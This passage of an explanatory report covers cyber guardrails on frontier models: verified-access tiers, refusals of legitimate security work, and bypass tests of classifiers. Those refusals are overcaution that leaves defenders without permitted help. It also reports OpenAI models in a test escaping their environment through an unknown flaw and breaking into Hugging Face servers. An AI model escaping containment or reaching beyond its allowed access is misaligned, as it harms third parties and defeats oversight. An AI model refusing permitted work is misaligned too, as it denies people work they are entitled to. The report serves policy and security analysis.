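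The Cyber Verification Program was for a wider group, but at first it offered only one level of access, to the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security and would soon reach partners' defensive tools. The October revision added Mythos models to the verification programme and created three tiers of access.

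| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | User limit | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, developing exploits and offensive tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids, researching the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None set |

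For Defense Access, an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its registration details, describes its security work and attests that its accounts have certain protections. Red Team Access also requires background checks, organisation-controlled devices and evidence of offensive work. An established testing firm can rely on one piece of evidence, such as a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. An in-house team must document its employer's security programme and its own experience, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

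Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications together with the US government, and applicants must show what they can't do under Red Team Access. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier without new approval for current models, so the most exclusive access still goes partly to organisations that Anthropic chose before it published these criteria. Every tier keeps the general bans on acts such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, and none relaxes the safeguards in other fields, such as biology.

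### What verification costs, and whom it leaves out

A company that expects to need help during an attack has to apply beforehand, because the published waiting times, though short for planned work, are long for an emergency. The intruder at Hugging Face moved through several groups of servers in one weekend, about as long as Anthropic aims to take for its quickest review. Anthropic warns that Red Team reviews currently take longer than two weeks because of high demand, and that access to Mythos through other cloud providers starts about five business days after approval. OpenAI's overview gives no target for review times.

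Some security teams object to AI companies keeping their data, which may reveal unknown flaws. Such a flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and disclosing it before a patch exists can put users at risk. Anthropic requires data retention to monitor for misuse, but makes an exception for internal work by organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models. OpenAI's trusted access doesn't include zero retention, which needs a separate arrangement. Both programmes therefore allow some confidential use, although a small customer may find it hard to get an exemption.

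Approval does not carry over from one account to another. OpenAI approves a person or service to use specified models and products in a particular workspace or API project. Anthropic approves one organisation, and it treats a customer's Claude account and developer account as separate organisations. Anthropic lets administrators add colleagues without a new application, but if a Red Team customer using the developer console exceeds its seat limit, every workspace there loses access until the customer is back within the limit.

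The programmes are partly open to volunteers. Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, and individuals can apply for Blue. However, they need paid plans and generally can't apply for the levels that cover exploit development. Very small companies face a similar barrier. A testing firm without one of Anthropic's standard proofs must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and document recent work, so a consultant working alone could not qualify by this route, however skilled.

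Consultants who qualify need further permission to use the model for clients. Anthropic considers each service separately, and it isn't yet accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. These rules make sense if unverified people could otherwise get unguarded answers through a verified account. But they also deny the benefits to small businesses that buy all their security from outsiders.

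Access can also depend on location. OpenAI says Daybreak isn't available in every region, and its support staff can't override a failed verification. Anthropic weighs an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone might divert the capabilities or that a government might compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The companies' terms don't list the affected countries, so an applicant may not know in advance whether better evidence would help.

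Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that such choices give AI companies a new kind of power over which defenders get the best tools. CX Today reports frustration among banks in Britain and elsewhere that wanted access to advanced defensive systems. OpenAI promised in April to use "clear, objective criteria" and said it did not think it appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. But its current terms include the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which an unknown researcher would struggle to prove.

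### Refusals after approval

Security researchers complain that verification doesn't make the models predictable. SecurityLab, a Russian security news site that drew on TechCrunch's July reporting, described verified users who sent the same request on different days and got a detailed answer, a cut-down one or a refusal. These are accounts from people in the industry, not measured rates, and they predate the October tiers. Anthropic also warns approved users that they may still run into refusals and blocks on permitted work, and OpenAI says some safeguards can remain even under Red.

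Verified users may still get refusals for several reasons. Relaxing a classifier does not undo the model's own refusal training, which is why OpenAI also offers specialised models. A setting may also be wrong. OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off until an administrator turns them on, and users of its Codex app may then have to turn them on as well. OpenAI suggests that new enterprise customers test their access by asking for a demonstration exploit for a known flaw in React, but cautions that a refusal could come from either a setup error or a policy limit. The customer may need OpenAI's help to find out which.

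The refusals matter most when a researcher needs a working exploit. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, said it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. An attacker might be unable to reach the faulty code, or might be able to exploit it only in a rare configuration. A controlled attack shows what an intruder could do and how urgently the owner should fix the flaw. After the repair, the researcher can repeat the attack to check that it fails.

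This is a good argument for giving some defenders access to exploit development, but not for giving it to everyone, because the exploit would work just as well for an attacker. Sometimes a safer substitute is enough. For a known flaw, the model could write a tool that checks whether the vulnerable version is present, which is one of the alternatives OpenAI describes. Such a check can't show how serious a newly discovered flaw is, because nobody yet knows what an attacker could do with it.

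Anthropic's access tiers put "vulnerability triage and validation" under Defense Access but exploit development under Red Team Access. Anley argues that triage and validation often require developing an exploit. Independent bug hunters can apply only for Defense Access, so they may be able to ask whether a flaw is real but not get the proof that a software company would accept.

### Why developers remain cautious

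Verification can admit the wrong person. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company's identity and professional checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". An attacker might present false documents or apply through a real company set up for the purpose. Anthropic tries to make this harder by asking for evidence in public registries, and says a LinkedIn page or screenshot usually isn't enough.

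A criminal could also skip the application and steal a verified user's account, which would be worth more than an ordinary one because it has looser safeguards. OpenAI's physical keys and the strong login checks Anthropic requires make sense as protection against such theft, though an individual Daybreak user who loses every key and recovery code may permanently lose the account. Anthropic currently requires Defense Access customers to replace API keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. From December 15, it will no longer allow long-lived API keys in that tier.

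Verification can also malfunction. OpenAI fixed a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, telling users who received a notice to apply again. It apologised and said the error was its own, but did not explain the cause. Some of those users presumably lost access without having done anything wrong.

Even a perfect identity check can show that someone works for a penetration-testing firm, but not that the target has agreed to a test. For that, AI companies rely largely on customers' promises and on monitoring after approval, and they can withdraw access. OpenAI advises customers whose agents can take sensitive actions to check each proposed action against the agreed scope before it runs. That check could use the contract for the test, which the AI company normally never sees.

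### The move to open-weight models

Critics argue that blocks drive honest researchers to open-weight models while doing little to stop attackers, who can use those models too. The first claim has some documented support. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 when hosted models refused to help with its investigation. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) describes security companies building products that can switch models after a refusal, some using open-weight models on their own computers. In July, fifteen vendors formed an alliance that has proposed a common design for this.

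Guardrails aren't the only reason for these choices. Hugging Face also saw a benefit in keeping the attacker's data and stolen credentials on its own systems. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of the vulnerability-research company Crowdfense, said his colleagues use leading cloud models mainly for reverse engineering. They prefer local models for finding and exploiting flaws because the material stays under their control, so looser guardrails would not bring that work back to cloud models. TechTarget also cites tests by Palo Alto Networks in which no model found more than 40% of the vulnerabilities and different models found different ones, which is a reason to use several models even if none of them refuses.

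Chris Thompson, head of the security company RemoteThreat, believes the restrictions push law-abiding specialists toward Chinese models such as GLM, but the published cases don't show what share of security teams has moved. Cisco Talos notes that most security teams can't realistically run top-tier models in-house because of the computing power, staff and research required. When a model blocks a task, those teams may have to do it by hand or drop it.

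The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence about attackers, because it shows an open-weight model helping a defender but not carrying out an attack. The attack came from OpenAI models running in a test, with reduced refusals and without the usual classifiers. Soon afterward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told Fortune that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails" and that open models would give defenders the same capabilities (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

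It also supports the main reply to the critics, that a guardrail on the strongest model withholds abilities attackers can't get elsewhere. According to OpenAI (2026), its models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape the test, then combined stolen credentials with further unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face's servers. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network the UK AI Security Institute had built. These results show what the strongest models can do, but how much a guardrail on them withholds depends on how far open-weight models lag behind.

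The advantage lasts only until freely available models catch up, and covers only tasks they can't already do. Forlini cites a report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 when it came out in June, so by then a guardrail on either of those would have withheld little from a capable attacker. David Sacks defended the government's action over Fable 5's failed guardrails in June, then argued in July that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". These positions are compatible if the guardrail separates tasks by how much the model adds to what freely available models can do. Astra may need a guardrail against building new exploit chains, but not against reading an intruder's logs, which GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face within hours.

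## Making the block narrower

A developer can block less than the whole topic of cybersecurity, even for users whose identity it has not checked. It has to base the decision on something more specific than the topic, such as how much the model adds to what other tools already offer, the form of the code, or the account's history. It can also train the classifier to make finer distinctions, or try to build a model that lacks the dangerous skill.

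### Blocking only what other models cannot do

Part of Fable 5's guardrail depends on uplift. Anthropic wants to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and considers it beneficial for the model to find and fix the rest. If this rule worked perfectly, honest users would lose only the answers they couldn't get elsewhere.

The rule depends heavily on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging program. Its discovery would have been grave in December 2021 but gives an attacker nothing today. The model's output is the same both times, and the rating changes only because, in Anthropic's words, "the baseline moved".

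To apply the rule, a developer needs a current record of what other tools can find. Log4Shell is an easy case because the date of its disclosure is known. For flaws that nobody has found yet, a developer can only estimate what other tools could find by running other models on a set of test flaws.

Suppose a new model finds 400 of 1,000 test flaws, and other available models find 250 of those 400. The rule should then block searches for the remaining 150. Six months later, newer models find 340 of the 400, so the rule should block only 60. A developer that has not repeated the test still blocks all 150, which protects nobody in the 90 cases where another model can now find the flaw. The developer also has to turn the test results into a description that a classifier can apply to unfamiliar code, which causes more mistakes.

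Fable 5 returned on July 1, 2026, but its users had to wait until September for permission to search source code for vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 5, released on July 24, lets every user do so. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, models try to find and exploit flaws in 228 open-source projects. According to Anthropic's system card, Opus 5 made at least some progress on 79.4% of the targets, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cyber guardrails. Much of what Fable 5 refused to look for was therefore probably available from a cheaper Anthropic model. However, the two models may have found different flaws, and a simple crash counts as progress, so Mythos 5 could still have been better at finding the most obscure flaws.

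The comparison also depends on which models count as available. GPT-5.5 may be able to find a flaw but refuse to look for it, in which case an attacker gains something from a second model that does the task. A fair comparison would cover only what an attacker can obtain, which means open-weight models and the answers that guarded models actually give. Otherwise two developers could each permit a task because the other's model can do it, even if both models had previously refused.

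A more basic objection is that the rule withholds the discoveries defenders need most. In December 2021, advance warning of Log4Shell would have been extremely valuable to the software's maintainers. Anthropic itself argues that defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds and responsibly discloses a flaw, and it cites the US government's view that such disclosure is usually "clearly in the national interest". That argument is about newly discovered flaws, the kind an uplift rule blocks. The rule makes more sense if maintainers of important software can get the same help through verified access.

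Fallback applies a rough version of the rule without measuring anything. When Fable 5 passes a flagged request to Opus 4.8, the user gets whatever help the older model is able to give and doesn't refuse. This approximation becomes too strict as other models improve, unless the developer updates the fallback model.

### Source code and compiled programs

Anthropic allows Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in binaries, a distinction that a classifier can detect from the material itself. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the form that a computer runs and that many companies sell. Anthropic reasons that a product's own developers have the source, while attackers often have only the binary.

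Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* predicts that the model's cyber classifiers will intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. In the company's tests, they blocked significantly fewer purely defensive sessions and still flagged nearly as many harmful examples. Outside testers also had little success against them:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the prohibited tasks, with prompting that probably would not work on others.
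- 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker made 150 attempts at each task and completed none.

This is the best published evidence that a developer can narrow a cyber guardrail considerably without making it easier to break, but it is weaker evidence that the newly permitted work is safe. Anthropic's harmful examples come from the categories it still blocks, so if an attacker uses Opus 5 to find a flaw in someone else's source code, that doesn't count as a miss.

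Distinguishing between source code and binaries can also let attackers through and block defenders. Many browsers and operating systems are built from published source code, which an attacker can search as easily as a maintainer can. A hospital that wants to check a medical device before connecting it to its network usually has only the binary. Anthropic acknowledges that some people scan binaries for harmless reasons, but still blocks the scanning.

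### Different boundaries for different accounts

A developer can also keep the usual boundary for most people and tighten it for accounts that look dangerous, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra. Account settings can also loosen the boundary. OpenAI reports that in its tests of verified access, the Daybreak Blue setting, which it is still extending to Astra users, raised Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% on tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, and from 7.4% to 76.9% on red-teaming tasks. Astra still completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests, many of them presumably beyond what Blue is meant to allow. It is difficult to assign people to the right settings.

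OpenAI relies on an account's behaviour over time. It may act against an account for dual-use work alone if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits or to research vulnerabilities at scale. But lawful penetration tests also escalate, because the tester finds a flaw, shows that it is exploitable, and combines it with others to show how far an intruder could get. Students who practise on deliberately vulnerable systems learn the same sequence.

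Suppose a million accounts include 100 attackers and 10,000 people who do lawful security work. An assessment correctly restricts 80 of the attackers, but also restricts 2,000 of the security workers and 500 other people. Only 0.25% of honest users lose anything, but one in five security workers loses most dual-use help, and 97% of the restricted accounts belong to honest people. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the error rate that matters, which is the rate among people with unusual but lawful habits.

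Users may be able to get the restriction lifted by applying for trusted access, if they can pass its identity checks. That helps an employee of an established security testing firm more than a teenager learning from practice exercises.

Anthropic uses account information to block fewer legitimate requests. It hasn't specified the trust signals it uses for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, but if they include a long account history without incidents, new customers will see more blocks than old ones for the same work. Opus 5 can be used without Anthropic retaining the customer's content, and customers who use it this way presumably have less of a record to count in their favour.

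### The biology revision

A better classifier could reduce wrong blocks without any information about the user. The best-documented attempt is Anthropic's revision of the biology classifier on Fable 5 in August 2026. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution, which lists the content it should allow and block, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then created new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

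| | At launch in June | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Lab results, symptoms and school biology | Almost all blocked | Far fewer blocks |
| Clinical tasks for health professionals | Almost all blocked | More help available |
| Virology, toxicology and molecular design | Blocked | Still blocked |
| Biology fallbacks, if the launch figure is set at 100 | 100 | About 15 |

Anthropic published the 85% reduction but not the rates used to calculate it. It also didn't publish how many harmful requests the classifier missed before and after the change, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it now misses more. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, reported how OpenAI's models handled both harmful and harmless requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless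 requests, up from 1%.

It is also unclear how much user complaints contributed. Anthropic says that reports of wrong blocks help it narrow its safeguards, but it attributes the new biology training data to the rewritten constitution. Training directly on wrongly blocked requests would target the classifier's mistakes, but the company would first have to separate honest complaints from those of attackers who want a looser filter.

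The same procedure should work for cybersecurity, where a developer can also describe harmless uses, consult experts and retrain, but it may not produce as large a gain. A question about a blood test has little in common with a plan to modify a virus, so a classifier can learn to allow the first while still blocking the second. Anthropic could leave professional research blocked and still help most people who ask about biology. Its example of dual use in medicine is the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom, and few users do work like that. In software, dual-use work includes finding out why a program crashes on certain input, which many programmers do every week.

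Fable 5's cyber classifier also started from a narrower policy than the one for biology. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all of biology at launch, but it never meant to block debugging or patching. Some of the biology improvement came from removing blocks that the company had always regarded as temporary. The closest equivalent in cybersecurity was the decision to allow source-code searches, and a developer can make that kind of change only once.

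A block can also widen again when a new model is more capable. Opus 5 answers biology questions without falling back to another model. Opus 5.5 is better at biology, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's, and its dual-use virology questions now fall back to Opus 5.

### Removing the skill from the model

All these methods leave the dangerous skill in the model and control who can use it. If a model never had the skill, no jailbreak could unlock it and no honest user would be blocked by mistake. The protection would also survive if the developer released the model's weights, whereas users can run an open-weight model without an external filter.

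One approach is to filter the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026) argues that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has learned it. It cites a 2025 experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues used a list of forbidden terms to filter the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. When someone tried to restore dangerous abilities through further training, this filtering was ten times more robust than the best safeguards added after training.

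That work concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer can remove specialist papers on pathogens and still have a model that programs well. A similar list for cybersecurity would remove bug reports, patch notes and programming manuals, because these explain how software fails. Filtering whole documents can discard good material along with the bad. Filtering individual tokens could keep more of the good material, but someone would still have to decide whether to classify a sentence about a memory error as programming or hacking instruction.

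Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model after training. Researchers often test it on WMDP, a set of questions about dangerous subjects that includes a cybersecurity part. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a method that greatly reduced a model's performance on the offensive cybersecurity questions with minimal loss in general computing knowledge. *AGT^AO* (2026) found that another method cut a model's computer science score from 50.0 to 15.0, while its own method left the score at 51.0.

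One fact in the second experiment shows why the separation is difficult. The researchers wanted the model to forget that Windows does not create an "LM hash", an old and weak form of stored password, when the password is long enough. An attacker could use this fact to judge which passwords are easy to crack, and an administrator could use it to decide how long the company's passwords should be.

These tests measure which facts a model can recall, but an agent with a web browser can look up any that were removed. The strongest models are dangerous because they can find flaws that nobody has written about, and the tests don't measure that ability. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) found that existing methods of removing material from programming models left them "practically unusable for code generation", and proposed a new method to limit the damage. It dealt with problematic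 code, such as copyrighted examples, which should be easier to isolate than a general skill.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. Opus 4.7 was notably better at programming than Opus 4.6, but its cyber results were mixed. thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports that it scored 73% on CyberGym, compared with 74% for Opus 4.6. On a Firefox test, it built a complete exploit in 1.2% of attempts, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.6, but its rate of partial success roughly doubled, from 22.8% to 45.2%. The effort may have slowed the growth of cyber skill, but measuring by how much would require a version of Opus 4.7 trained without it.

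For the next two Opus models, Anthropic avoided training on cyber tasks altogether. The skill grew anyway.

| Test, with safeguards off | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz targets with at least some progress | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox complete exploits, out of 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |

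Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was clearly behind at exploiting them. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes this partly to the missing training. That may be right, but Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to break into software either, so Mythos 5 may be ahead partly because it is a more capable model. But the UK AI Security Institute found an early version of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. That version took over one weakly defended company network in eight of ten attempts.

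Anthropic attributes the improvement to general ability, and one of its examples of good programming suggests how that happens. Given a real bug in a popular package manager (a program that installs other software), Opus 5 found the underlying cause and fixed a case that the community's patch had missed. Attackers also look for cases that patches miss. Training a model to understand why code fails, try unusual inputs and persist until something works makes it better at both fixing software and attacking it.

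Removing the skill from a model would also take it away from verified defenders, so a developer would have to train and maintain a second model for them. With a guardrail, the developer can lift the block for one user and keep it for another. Opus 5 became substantially better at attacks without any training meant to teach them, so Anthropic put classifiers on it, with tighter limits on some cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 had.
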